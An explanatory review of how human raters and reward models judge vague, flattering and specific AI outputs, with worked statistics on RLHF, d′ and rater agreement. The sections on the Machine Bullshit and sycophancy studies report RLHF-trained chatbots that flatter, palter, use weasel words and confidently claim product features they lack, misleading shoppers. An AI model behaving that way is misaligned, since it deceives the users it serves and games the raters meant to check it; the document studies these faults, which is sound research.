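# How well human raters tell vague praise from specific, checkable content in AI outputs

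## What raters are asked to tell apart

Companies that build chatbots and writing assistants pay people to judge their outputs. A rater reads a prompt and one or more outputs, then gives a score, attaches a label such as "specific" or "not specific", or picks the better of two outputs, which is recorded as a preference label. Developers rely on preference labels because nobody has a formula for a good comment on an essay, but most people can say which of two comments they would rather receive.

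### From a pick to a habit

The picks train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(output A beats output B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward. Training adjusts r until the predicted win rates match the raters' picks. If A wins 55% of its comparisons with B, their rewards end up differing by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The developer then trains the chatbot itself to produce outputs with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is trained on the raters' picks but not their reasons, so a comment picked for being kind counts as much as one picked for being right.

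In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how the last stage of training affects a small bias in the labels. In the ideal case, training multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with that multiplier among the original model's outputs, meaning that outputs with the trait have a higher multiplier on average. The theorem holds for any trait, including vagueness. If half of a chatbot's answers are vague, and the vague ones win 55% of comparisons with the others, the trained chatbot is vague 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10.

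In their own experiment, the researchers studied agreement with a user's false belief. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and on roughly 30–40% of prompts the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers drew many answers and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The procedure therefore amplifies good judgement as readily as bad, so what raters can see matters a great deal. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

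*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from two small Llama models in simulated shopping conversations before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses earned a perfect evaluator rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric also rose by 39.8% and evasive qualifiers by 26.8%, according to an AI judge. These results don't establish that vagueness earned the higher ratings, because unverified claims and misleading half-truths rose even more, by 55.6% and 57.8%, and an invented product feature can please a shopper at least as much as fluent but empty text.

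### Vague, flattering, specific, checkable, true

Vague text commits to so little that almost no fact could show it wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two answers to a question about exercise. The first is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The second is that regular exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk". A clinical trial could refute the second answer, but it is hard to think of a result that would refute the first. Vague text is therefore often true, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues conjecture that vague answers draw fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to falsify.

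Flattery is praise or agreement given to please the recipient, whether or not the work merits it. A single sentence seldom shows whether it is flattery, because the same words may be deserved on one essay and undeserved on another. Seeing whether the praise changes when the work gets worse would settle it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) had seven language models from 2024 comment on lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers. General praise appeared in all 35 texts from each model. This does not prove flattery, because each plan may have had something good in it and GPT-4o, one of the seven models, did the coding. But praise that appears every time cannot help a student judge whether the plan was good.

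Specific text refers to details of the case at hand and would not fit most other cases, but it need not contain anything a reader could look up. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) gave their raters the example of a speaker who loves tennis. An enthusiastic reply about Roger Federer counts as specific, but "That's nice" does not. The Federer reply is clearly about tennis, yet it contains almost nothing that anyone would want to verify.

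A claim is checkable if you can say what evidence would confirm or refute it. It has been checked only if someone has looked for that evidence. Its truth doesn't depend on whether it is checkable or has been checked.

### Five comments on one paragraph

The quickest way to sort comments is the transfer test, which counts a comment as generic if it would fit a different piece of work equally well. Writing teachers had this idea long before chatbots. In *Responding to Student Writing*, Sommers (1982) studied how 35 teachers at two American universities commented on drafts and found that most of their comments could be "rubber-stamped, from text to text".

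One of her examples is a student's paragraph in favour of nuclear power. The student writes that environmentalists have made coal unacceptable and that solar and wind power "have not yet received the technology necessary to use them", which leaves nuclear power. The student thinks it is a shame that too many people oppose it as unsafe, and argues that the country should build more plants. Suppose the student gets these five comments.

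| Comment | Would it fit other essays on nuclear power? | Can one check it against the paragraph? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A thoughtful, well-organised piece with a strong voice." | Nearly all | Hardly | No clear answer |
| "You deal with coal, then solar and wind, before you propose nuclear power, so your proposal arrives as the option that is left." | Few | Yes | Yes |
| "You report that opponents call nuclear power unsafe, but you never answer them here." | Few | Yes | Yes |
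| "Your figure for the cost of a new reactor makes the case concrete." | Few | Yes | No: there is no such figure |
| "I can't tell whether you mean that solar panels are not good enough yet, or that we have no way to store their power. Your sentence allows both." | Few | Yes | Yes |

The remark about a strong voice may be sincere and even deserved, but it fails the transfer test because it would apply equally well to an essay that argued the opposite.

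The praise for the order of the argument and the complaint about the unanswered opponents both pass, so how pleasant a comment is to read doesn't show whether it has content. Harsh comments can also lack content. The teachers in Sommers's study often gave harsh, vague commands such as "think more about your audience", and their students told her that revising after such a comment became a guessing game.

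The remark about the cost of a reactor also passes the transfer test, but it is false. It praises the student for giving a figure in a particular paragraph, and a rater who rereads that paragraph will find within ten seconds that no figure is there. Without checking, the rater will probably take the remark for the work of an attentive reader. The transfer test measures only how many other essays a comment would fit, not whether the comment is true of the essay it was written about. The remark is also flattery, and it is as specific as an accurate comment would be.

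The comment on solar panels is hedged but specific. It states exactly what the commenter does not know and which words caused the doubt, so anyone can reread the sentence and check whether it allows both readings. No reader could contradict "some readers might feel that certain parts could perhaps be clearer". Both comments sound cautious, so a rater who judges by tone will treat them alike. A rater who looks for words on a list might do the same. In their instructions to an AI judge, Liang and colleagues describe weasel words as ambiguous or evasive language and list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical signs, but honest commenters need those words too. A hedge that includes a number can be even more exact. One outcome shows little about whether "I am 70% sure" was accurate, but about 70 of a hundred such statements should turn out right, which someone can check by counting.

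The fair comparison in the transfer test is with other essays on the same question. "Great insights on nuclear power" does not fit an essay on whaling, but only because a topic word has been added to a stock phrase. Even among essays on the same question, how specific a comment is remains a matter of degree. The praise for dealing with coal first would fit any classmate's essay that built the paragraph the same way. A generic comment can also be right, since many essays do need more evidence.

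Designers of AI writing tools already apply something close to the test. For *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten writing tutors, some of whom complained that ChatGPT's feedback was too general; one compared it to "the classmate who didn't do the reading". The researchers then built their own tool and audited 36 pieces of its praise, asking separately whether each was appropriate for the sentence and whether it was specific to the details there. All 36 were appropriate and 33 were specific. They were right to ask the questions separately, since a single question about appropriateness would have missed the three that weren't specific. The auditors were two of the tool's own designers, so the high score deserves some caution.

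Which fault a rater catches also matters in practice. In the shopping conversations, Liang and colleagues estimated how each kind of bad text affected the quality of the resulting purchase. Unverified claims were associated with clearly worse purchases, both before and after RLHF, but they found no detectable harm from empty rhetoric. A rater who rejected every vague answer but checked no claims would therefore have missed much of what misled the buyers.

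### Noticing, preferring and checking

A rater can recognise a comment as generic and still choose it because it is short or kind, or because it praises the rater's own work. Another may always choose the specific comment but be unable to explain what was wrong with the vague one. A rater who spots every vague comment and always prefers the specific one will reward a fabrication when choosing a comment that cites a made-up reactor figure over "a thoughtful, well-organised piece".

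Noticing, preferring and checking therefore need different experiments. To measure noticing, a researcher asks raters to label texts already known to be vague or specific. To measure preference, the researcher shows raters two versions of a text that differ mainly in how vague they are, and asks which is better without mentioning vagueness. To measure checking, the researcher plants false claims in a text and counts how many the raters find. A good result in one experiment does not guarantee a good result in another, and a common mistake is to treat a preference for specific text as proof that raters verified it.

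### Hits, false alarms and d′

The standard measure of how well raters notice vagueness comes from the psychology of perception. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of vague texts that a rater flags as vague, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of specific texts that the rater flags as vague by mistake.

Of 100 vague texts, Rater A flags 80 and Rater B flags 95. A also flags 20 of the specific texts, while B flags 60, which is most of them. Judging raters only by the share of vague texts they flag would favor B, and would give a perfect score to someone who flagged every text.

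The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates the ability to tell texts apart from mere readiness to flag them. It assumes that every text strikes the rater as more or less vague, that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for the vague texts and one for the specific, and that the rater flags whatever lies above some cutoff. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

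d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and 80% becomes 0.84. For A this gives 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. For B it gives 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. If A simply lowered the cutoff until 95 vague texts were caught, A would wrongly flag about 48 specific texts, where B flags 60. B catches more because B flags more, and discriminates less.

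Overall accuracy on this test set is 80% for A and 67.5% for B. The gap shrinks if the two raters see one vague and one specific text side by side and pick the vaguer one. A comparison needs no cutoff, so B's readiness to flag doesn't cause errors. Under the same assumptions, A would be right about 88% of the time and B about 84%. Part of what looks like poor judgement in a labelling task may therefore be a badly placed cutoff.

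### From agreement to accuracy

To compute d′ one has to know which texts really are vague. Often nobody does, and researchers report instead how far the raters agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will still agree half the time when there are two equally common labels. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

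Chance agreement is the agreement expected if labels were paired at random from the whole pool. The agreement score is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they disagree more often than that.

Under some simplifying assumptions, alpha can be turned into an estimate of accuracy. Let half the texts be vague and half specific, let every rater be right with probability a on both sorts, and let their errors be independent. Two raters disagree when one of them is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2a(1 − a). Since half of all labels read "vague", two labels drawn at random from the pool differ half the time. So

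α ≈ 1 − 2a(1 − a)/½ = 1 − 4a + 4a² = (2a − 1)²,

and, for raters who do better than a coin, a ≈ (1 + √α)/2.

Because of the square, alpha can be low even when raters are fairly accurate. Raters who are right 80% of the time, like A, produce an alpha of only 0.36, and an alpha of 0.80 requires raters who are right about 95% of the time. Adiwardana and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each of 1,477 chatbot replies and report an alpha of 0.30 for specificity, which converts to an accuracy of about 77%. If the classes were equally common, raters of that accuracy should agree on 65% of replies. The reported agreement was 66%, so that assumption was roughly right in this case.

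The accuracy estimated from alpha can be far too low when most texts are vague. If nine texts in ten are vague, the same 77% raters will have an alpha of about 0.13, because more of their agreement is expected by chance. The estimate can also be too high if raters share a habit of over-flagging. Two raters like B would have an alpha of about 0.18, which converts to 71% when their true accuracy is 67.5%. Alpha also can't distinguish a group that is right 77% of the time from one that is wrong 77% of the time, since both agree equally often, so telling them apart requires outside evidence. The most doubtful assumption is that raters make errors independently, since, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, shared working conditions may push them towards the same mistake.

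## Asking raters to label vague text directly

The most direct way to learn whether people notice vague text is to show them some and ask. Google did this in 2020 with short chatbot replies, and the raters did fairly well. Researchers at Princeton and Berkeley did it in 2025 with longer sales talk, and their raters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The raters' tasks differed too much to compare the two results directly.

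### Sensible, then specific

Around 2020, many chatbots answered "I don't know" to all sorts of questions, because that reply is seldom wrong. Adiwardana and colleagues, who were building a Google chatbot named Meena, wanted an evaluation that would detect such replies. They asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in the conversation, and told them to answer no if it seemed confusing, illogical, out of context, factually wrong or otherwise off. Workers who answered yes then judged whether the reply was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" fails as a reply to a remark about tennis because it could follow dozens of other remarks, so the workers were in effect applying the transfer test.

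To show why asking only about sensibleness was not enough, the researchers wrote GenericBot, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot, so a developer who looked only at sensibleness would have preferred GenericBot. On specificity, GenericBot scored zero and DialoGPT 39%. The researchers' headline figure, the average of the two scores, correctly ranked DialoGPT higher, at 51% to GenericBot's 35%.

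GenericBot's replies can serve as planted test items because they are known in advance to be vague. Raters labelled none of them specific, which is a perfect hit rate, but the replies were very easy to judge. Anyone who saw "I don't know" several times in one sitting would also have learned to recognise it. Calculating d′ also requires a false-alarm rate, which needs replies known to be specific, and the study had none. The closest substitute is a set of replies that people wrote to the same prompts. Raters called 94% of those sensible but only 69% specific. Adiwardana and colleagues attribute this to the writers sometimes running out of ideas, interest or knowledge. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how many of the rejected replies were vague and how many were mislabelled.

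Workers agreed less about specificity (alpha = 0.30) than about sensibleness (alpha = 0.42). An alpha of 0.30 corresponds to workers who are right about 77% of the time. The researchers had tried other questions in pilot studies, and the more subjective ones produced even less agreement.

The combined scores were much steadier than the individual labels. When the researchers evaluated the same model seven times, with new replies each time, its combined score had a standard deviation of only 2%. Crowd workers also labeled 17% of replies from XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, as specific. Four Mandarin-speaking volunteers, who hadn't seen those labels, labeled 19% of the replies in a subset of the conversations as specific. If each worker is right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 92% of the time, so noisy labels can produce a reliable score when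 combined. But a bias shared by all the workers would also produce steady scores.

### What became of the specificity question

Google reused the question two years later for a larger chatbot. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, kept the same 1,477 conversations and counted a reply as specific if at least three of five workers said yes. But they found that better chatbots could pass this test without being much use. If someone asks how to throw a ball, for example, the chatbot might answer that you first pick it up and then throw it. That answer makes sense and fits hardly any other question, but it doesn't help. A better answer would explain how to swing the arm and when to let go.

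The transfer test can't separate those answers, because both are plainly about throwing a ball. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore had workers also label whether a reply was interesting, meaning that it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or that it was unexpected, witty or insightful. For this label, raters judge a reply's effect on the reader rather than a fact about the reply, such as whether it would fit elsewhere, and an invented fact can arouse curiosity very well. In one of the paper's examples, an early draft from LaMDA told a user that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had helped to inspire Miró, although he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s.

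For such cases the team measured groundedness, which is the percentage of replies supported by a known source, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. Vague replies make no such claims, so they are left out of the calculation. To account for vague replies, the team also measured informativeness, which divides the same supported replies by all replies. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 100 replies make claims and sources support 40 of them. Groundedness is 80% and informativeness is 40%. If the chatbot replaces the ten unsupported replies with "That's a great idea", groundedness rises to 100%. If it then replaces 30 of the supported replies in the same way, groundedness stays at 100% but informativeness falls to 10%.

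By this time the specificity labels no longer served only to grade a finished chatbot. LaMDA generated several candidate replies and chose among the safe ones by a score learned from the workers' labels:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

A reply that is certain to make sense but has no chance of counting as specific or interesting scores 3. A reply must make sense to count as specific, so a specific but uninteresting reply needs at least a 75% chance of making sense to score as high. The formula still favors a safe platitude over a riskier, specific reply, though much less than a score for sense alone would.

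Other researchers adapted the question slightly. Bae, Kwak and colleagues used Meena's metric in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) for a Korean chatbot that telephones elderly people. For the social-dialogue part of *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Hardy, Paranjape and colleagues reversed the question by asking users to mark replies that were not specific to what they had said and "could have been used in many different situations". These raters had held the conversations themselves, so they knew better than any onlooker what they had meant. They rated TextDavinci best for fluency, sense, humanness and interest, but rated the replies of Davinci, an older related model, as the most specific. Users were about equally inclined to keep talking to either model, so being more specific evidently wasn't enough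 to make Davinci the favourite.

Asking raters whether a reply makes sense has become less useful as chatbots have improved. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), human judges gave all the systems high marks for making sense, and three systems scored between 0.84 and 0.85. The study focused instead on the trade-off between being specific and staying within what a source supports. A chatbot can do well at staying within the source by saying little.

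Some recent evaluations ask raters to tick faults from a list. In *MEDAL* (2025), annotators marked whether each fault was present in a chatbot's side of a conversation, and on average they agreed in over 89% of cases. Agreement was above 95% for false or unsafe content but about 74% for repetitiveness, which is more a matter of taste. These figures are not corrected for chance, so they overstate the raters' reliability when a fault is rare. If one conversation in forty contained unsafe content, two people who each ticked that box at random one time in forty would also agree 95% of the time.

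### Four kinds of bullshit

In the study with the shopping conversations described earlier, Liang and colleagues gave raters a harder task. They divided "bullshit," which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true, into four kinds.

Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive-sounding text without substance, such as "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." Weasel words are vague qualifiers that let the speaker avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." Paltering is misleading someone with literally true statements, as when a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without support, such as the claim that a drone delivery system brings "significant reductions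 in delivery time".

Empty rhetoric and weasel words are vague, but paltering and unverified claims can be specific, and raters need outside knowledge or fact-checking to catch them. A combined score for all four would therefore be a poor measure of how well raters notice vagueness. Liang and colleagues connect empty rhetoric with older psychological work on statements that only seem deep, which Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) studied in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*.

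The categories overlap even in the examples. "Studies suggest our product may help" hedges, but it also cites studies without naming them, so it could fairly be called an unverified claim. The drone sentence contains no number, so someone could reasonably call it empty rhetoric. A rater judging one category at a time must decide whether a fault from a similar category counts.

The texts came from BullshitEval, a collection of 2,400 scenarios that the researchers wrote for 100 kinds of AI assistant. Each assistant has something to sell or recommend, and often has unfavorable information about it. For example, a car salesman's assistant may have information that the red car's engine misfires. Users ask for an overview or a recommendation, or ask a leading question, such as whether they are right to assume that a fund's risks are not a concern.

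### Twelve hundred people, one judgement each

For their main human study, the researchers drew 30 scenarios and asked about each of the four faults separately. Ten people judged each combination of scenario and fault, giving 1,200 judgements, each from a different person. Each participant read the definitions and one exchange between a user and an assistant, then said whether the reply contained the fault and explained the answer in a sentence or two. The median time was about five minutes. The researchers removed anyone who finished in under a minute or gave no reasonable explanation, so carelessness is less likely to explain the results here than in most crowd work.

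They had an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, label replies for the same faults and compared its labels with those chosen by the majority of the ten people. Cohen's kappa in the table measures this agreement and corrects for chance, much as alpha does for a whole group of raters.

| Fault | Alpha among the people | Replies where the AI judge matched the human majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
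| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0.21 |

All four alphas are lower than the 0.30 that Meena's workers reached. Each person judged only one reply, which makes it impossible to calculate anyone's hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. Participants also had no other replies to compare when deciding how much hedging was too much. Meena's workers had a worked example and a question that they could answer by imagining other conversations. Whether a sentence "adds substance" is harder to judge that way, because it depends on what the reader already knows and wants.

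### What a low alpha leaves open

The most pessimistic explanation is that the raters guessed. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) reports a possible case, in which roughly a thousand crowd workers compared chatbot replies. The average kappa between them was negative, which the researchers took as a likely sign of random guessing.

By a rough calculation, if ten people labelled 30 replies by tossing coins, alpha would usually be within about 0.03 of zero. The bullshit study's alpha for weasel words is no better than coin tosses could produce. Its alphas for the other faults, 0.11 and 0.18, are well outside that range, so at least some raters were responding to something in the text when they judged those faults.

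Labels can be useful even when alpha is very low. If half the texts have the fault and raters make independent errors, raters who are right 60% of the time have an alpha of only about 0.04. But if 25 of them vote on each text, the majority is right about 85% of the time. That gain depends on the errors being independent, which can't be verified from alpha.

Ten votes improve accuracy less than 25 do, and they can tie. Liang and colleagues counted a tie as a yes. Under that rule, ten raters who are each right 60% of the time would correctly flag about 83% of the texts that have the fault but correctly pass only about 63% of those that don't.

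Alpha may also be low because nearly all the texts belong in the same category. Adiwardana and colleagues found this with XiaoIce. Workers agreed on specificity for 81% of its replies, compared with 66% of Meena's, but alpha was only 0.40 for XiaoIce and 0.30 for Meena, because so few of XiaoIce's replies were specific.

Something similar probably happened with weasel words. The AI judge matched the human majority on 25 of 30 replies, but a kappa of 0.21 implies that chance alone would have produced nearly 24 matches, which requires both to have given most replies the same label. Liang and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this imbalance. An alpha of 0.03 would correspond to raters who are right about 65% of the time if nine in ten replies contained weasel words, and about 59% of the time if half did. So the imbalance explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it. For the other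 three faults, the same calculation gives a chance match rate of about half, so there is no sign that the sample was lopsided.

Unclear definitions are a more serious rival explanation, because they can produce a low alpha even among raters who make no mistakes. Suppose half the raters call any "may" or "some" a weasel word and flag 95% of replies. The other half flag a hedge only when the speaker is plainly dodging something, which they find in 5% of replies. Each group applies its own rule perfectly, but alpha is 0.10. Adding raters doesn't help, because a majority vote of 25 would only show which group had more raters.

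This explanation suits the study well, since honest hedges use the same words as evasive ones. The participants also saw only the question and the reply, not the private facts given to the assistant. To tell honest doubt from evasion, you often need to know what the speaker knew. The missing facts matter even more for paltering, because the fault lies in what the speaker leaves out. "The fund has demonstrated strong returns" sounds fine to a reader who doesn't know about the risks. The alpha of 0.11 for paltering therefore reflects judgments people made without the facts they needed.

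Some texts may also be borderline, and the raters right to split. *Spot The Bot* (2020) makes this case for a different label. Its raters read conversations and said which speakers were human, and the researchers argue that a bot that fools one of two raters has done better than one that fools neither. By the same reasoning, a 5–5 split on whether a reply is empty rhetoric may accurately reflect that the reply is half empty, but a yes-or-no answer key would count five of the raters as wrong.

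To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have each rater label a few dozen replies, including some rewritten so that the right answer is known, and give half the raters the assistant's private facts. The facts should help raters who had lacked evidence but not those who were guessing. If the definitions were the problem, each rater would be consistent across replies but disagree with other raters.

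### The AI judge and the human majority

The AI judge matched the human majority on 70% to 90% of replies, but this is hard to interpret for the same reasons. With only 30 replies per fault, a 70% match is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 83%. A mismatch can also occur because the majority is wrong. If each of the ten raters were right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 73% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match it only that often. A 70% match could therefore come from a very good judge compared with unreliable raters, or from a mediocre judge.

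When Liang and colleagues looked only at replies on which at least 80% of people agreed, the AI judge matched the majority every time for all four faults, a kappa of 1. They don't report how many replies this included. It must be between two and 30 per fault, because kappa can't reach 1 unless both labels occur. If errors were independent and the faults evenly spread, alphas like those in the table would leave about 12 such replies for empty rhetoric and about five for weasel words. A judge that is right 70% of the time would get five in a row about one time in six. Replies with this much agreement are also likely to be easier to label, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that the judge would do as well on the rest.

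In a further study, the researchers showed 300 other people the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. Of the individual answers, 96% endorsed the judge on empty rhetoric, 92% on paltering, 90% on weasel words and 89% on unverified claims. For every reply, a majority of raters agreed with the judge.

By contrast, the majority verdict of the unaided raters had differed from the judge's on nine of 30 replies for empty rhetoric. Reading the reasoning may have helped people notice things they had overlooked, which would be good news for anyone designing a rating task. Or people may have gone along with a fluent explanation, a danger that Liang and colleagues acknowledge and call anchoring. Showing some participants an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict would have helped distinguish these possibilities, because if they had endorsed that too, the 96% would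 mean very little.

### What training did to each fault

The study's best-known result is that training a chatbot to please people increases all four faults, and the counts behind it came from the same AI judge. The table gives the reported increases in three settings. Marketplace is the set of simulated shopping conversations, and Political Neutrality is a set of prompts about political opinions, conspiracy theories and human rights.

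| Fault | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

On political prompts, unlike in the shopping conversations, vague qualifiers increased the most. This may be because a firm political answer will annoy somebody, while a shopper with a definite requirement is pleased to hear that a product meets it.

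In one of the study's examples, a vague claim replaces a disappointing answer. A customer insists on a television with an OLED display. Before training, the chatbot says that the panel type isn't specified for two of the sets and that the third has an LED panel. After training, it says that the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The reply still doesn't say whether they are OLED sets, but the customer could easily conclude that they are.

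Random errors by the judge would shrink the measured increases rather than create them. For example, a judge that flags 75% of faulty replies and 25% of sound ones would turn a true rise of 20 percentage points into an apparent rise of 10. Bias from tone is a greater worry. If training made the replies more enthusiastic, and the judge wrongly flagged enthusiastic replies as vague, the counts would show an increase in vagueness that never happened. The near-identical increases for all four faults on BullshitEval are consistent with this bias, but also with a real change that affected all four at once. Both human studies drew their replies from BullshitEval, so they don't directly test the shopping and political counts.

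A narrower test from the same study depends less on the judge's taste. A product table showed whether an item had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed, so a language model only had to identify what the chatbot had claimed. When the information was missing, one of the two chatbots, Llama-3-8b, said so or expressed uncertainty 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. Its share of confident yeses rose from 21% to 85%. On this measure, training replaced honest uncertainty with definite claims, so a rater checking for vague answers would have preferred the chatbot after training.

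The chatbots were also trained on preferences from another language model rather than from people. They came from an earlier project, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and supplied the preferences. The result therefore shows what happens when a chatbot learns to satisfy a simulated customer, and real raters might have rewarded different faults.

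The project tested trained chatbots on 200 real people, who had to shop for an item with a required feature. Those who used a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average right after the conversation. Once buyers learned whether their purchase had the feature, the group's average fell to 2.65. So real people also gave good ratings to a chatbot that had misled many of them. But the experiment mostly concerned false or misleading product information, so it can't show whether people would be as easily pleased by vague text.

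Training a chatbot on how people felt about a conversation doesn't always make it vaguer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, averaging about half an hour. Each participant had said afterwards how positive or negative they felt. The researchers trained a reward model on those answers and the listeners' facial expressions, then used it to train a chatbot. They report that the chatbot became more specific. In friendly conversation, people are often pleased by a remark about what they have just said, and the chatbot has no missing product information to cover up.

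## Comparing answers that differ mainly in vagueness or flattery

Raters who pick the better of two answers don't need a definition of vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such picks using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: vagueness, flattery, length, jargon or list formatting. They showed the pairs to people, to reward models and to chatbots acting as judges.

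### Rewriting each answer twice

Two existing answers rarely differ only in vagueness, because the vaguer one may also be longer or come from a worse chatbot. A researcher can ask a language model to make a specific answer vague without changing anything else, but the model often changes other things too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed that comparing a text with its rewrite can be misleading. They deliberately chose a silly question, whether a reward model scores a film review differently if it starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to start with a consonant. One review full of typos had a reward of −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the reward. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked. When it rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again,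 the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made their matched pairs the same way. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to be vague, and then rewrote the vague version to be specific. The comparison was between the two rewrites, and the original answer dropped out. If v and s are the rewards that the vague and specific content would earn on their own, and e₁ and e₂ are the side effects of the first and second rewrite, the measured difference is

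(s + e₂) − (v + e₁) = (s − v) + (e₂ − e₁).

The side effects of rewriting cancel if they are the same on average in both directions. Typo correction meets that condition, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting.

### Skew and miscalibration

The study reports two numbers for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher reward:

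Skew = (1/N) Σ 1(Δsᵢ > 0),

where N is the number of pairs, Δsᵢ is the reward of the vague (or flattering, or longer) version of pair i minus the reward of the other version, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority pick different versions:

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1(Δsᵢ > 0) − hᵢ|,

where hᵢ is 1 if most of the people chose the vague version and 0 if they chose the specific one. Here is an invented example with five pairs.

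| Pair | Reward, vague version | Reward, specific version | Model's pick | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | Vague | Specific |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Specific | Specific |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Vague | Specific |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Specific | Vague |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | Vague | Vague |

The model's skew is 3/5, or 60%, and the people's is 2/5, or 40%. Miscalibration is 60% because the model and the people disagree on three of the five pairs (1, 3 and 4). Both numbers are needed because a model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. Neither accounts for the size of the reward gap, so pair 3, where the rewards are nearly equal, counts as much as pair 5.

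### Who judged the answers

The researchers recruited 300 people per feature for flattery, length, jargon and list formatting through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had passed Prolific's test for AI rating work, so they probably resembled the raters AI companies hire. Each saw a question and two answers, picked one or declared a tie, and wrote a short justification. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the result.

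For vagueness, three of the researchers judged all 100 pairs of answers themselves instead of using Prolific, because they thought the judging would often take specialist knowledge. The questions were about research on language technology, with 78 taken from an existing collection and 22 generated by the researchers.

That was a reasonable way to find out which answer an expert would prefer. But these three people had helped to design the study, and they would presumably have recognised the style of a vague rewrite after seeing a few. The "human preference" on vagueness is therefore the preference of three specialists who were looking for vagueness, and we can't infer from it how a paid rater would judge the same answers.

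### What people and models chose

People chose the flattering version about half the time. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

When answers differed mainly in vagueness, the reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the three researchers chose it. The models disagreed with the researchers' majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The AI judges also chose vague answers much more often than the researchers did. All four reward models learned from the same collection of preference labels, which could explain why they all favored vague answers.

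One pair of answers addressed how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer mentioned the shift to transformer models such as BERT and GPT. The vague one listed headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Prospective Trajectories", with a few general words under each. The paper's researchers preferred the specific answer, but the vague one got the higher reward. As the paper abridges it, even the specific answer names families of models but no particular study, so it was only somewhat less vague than the other.

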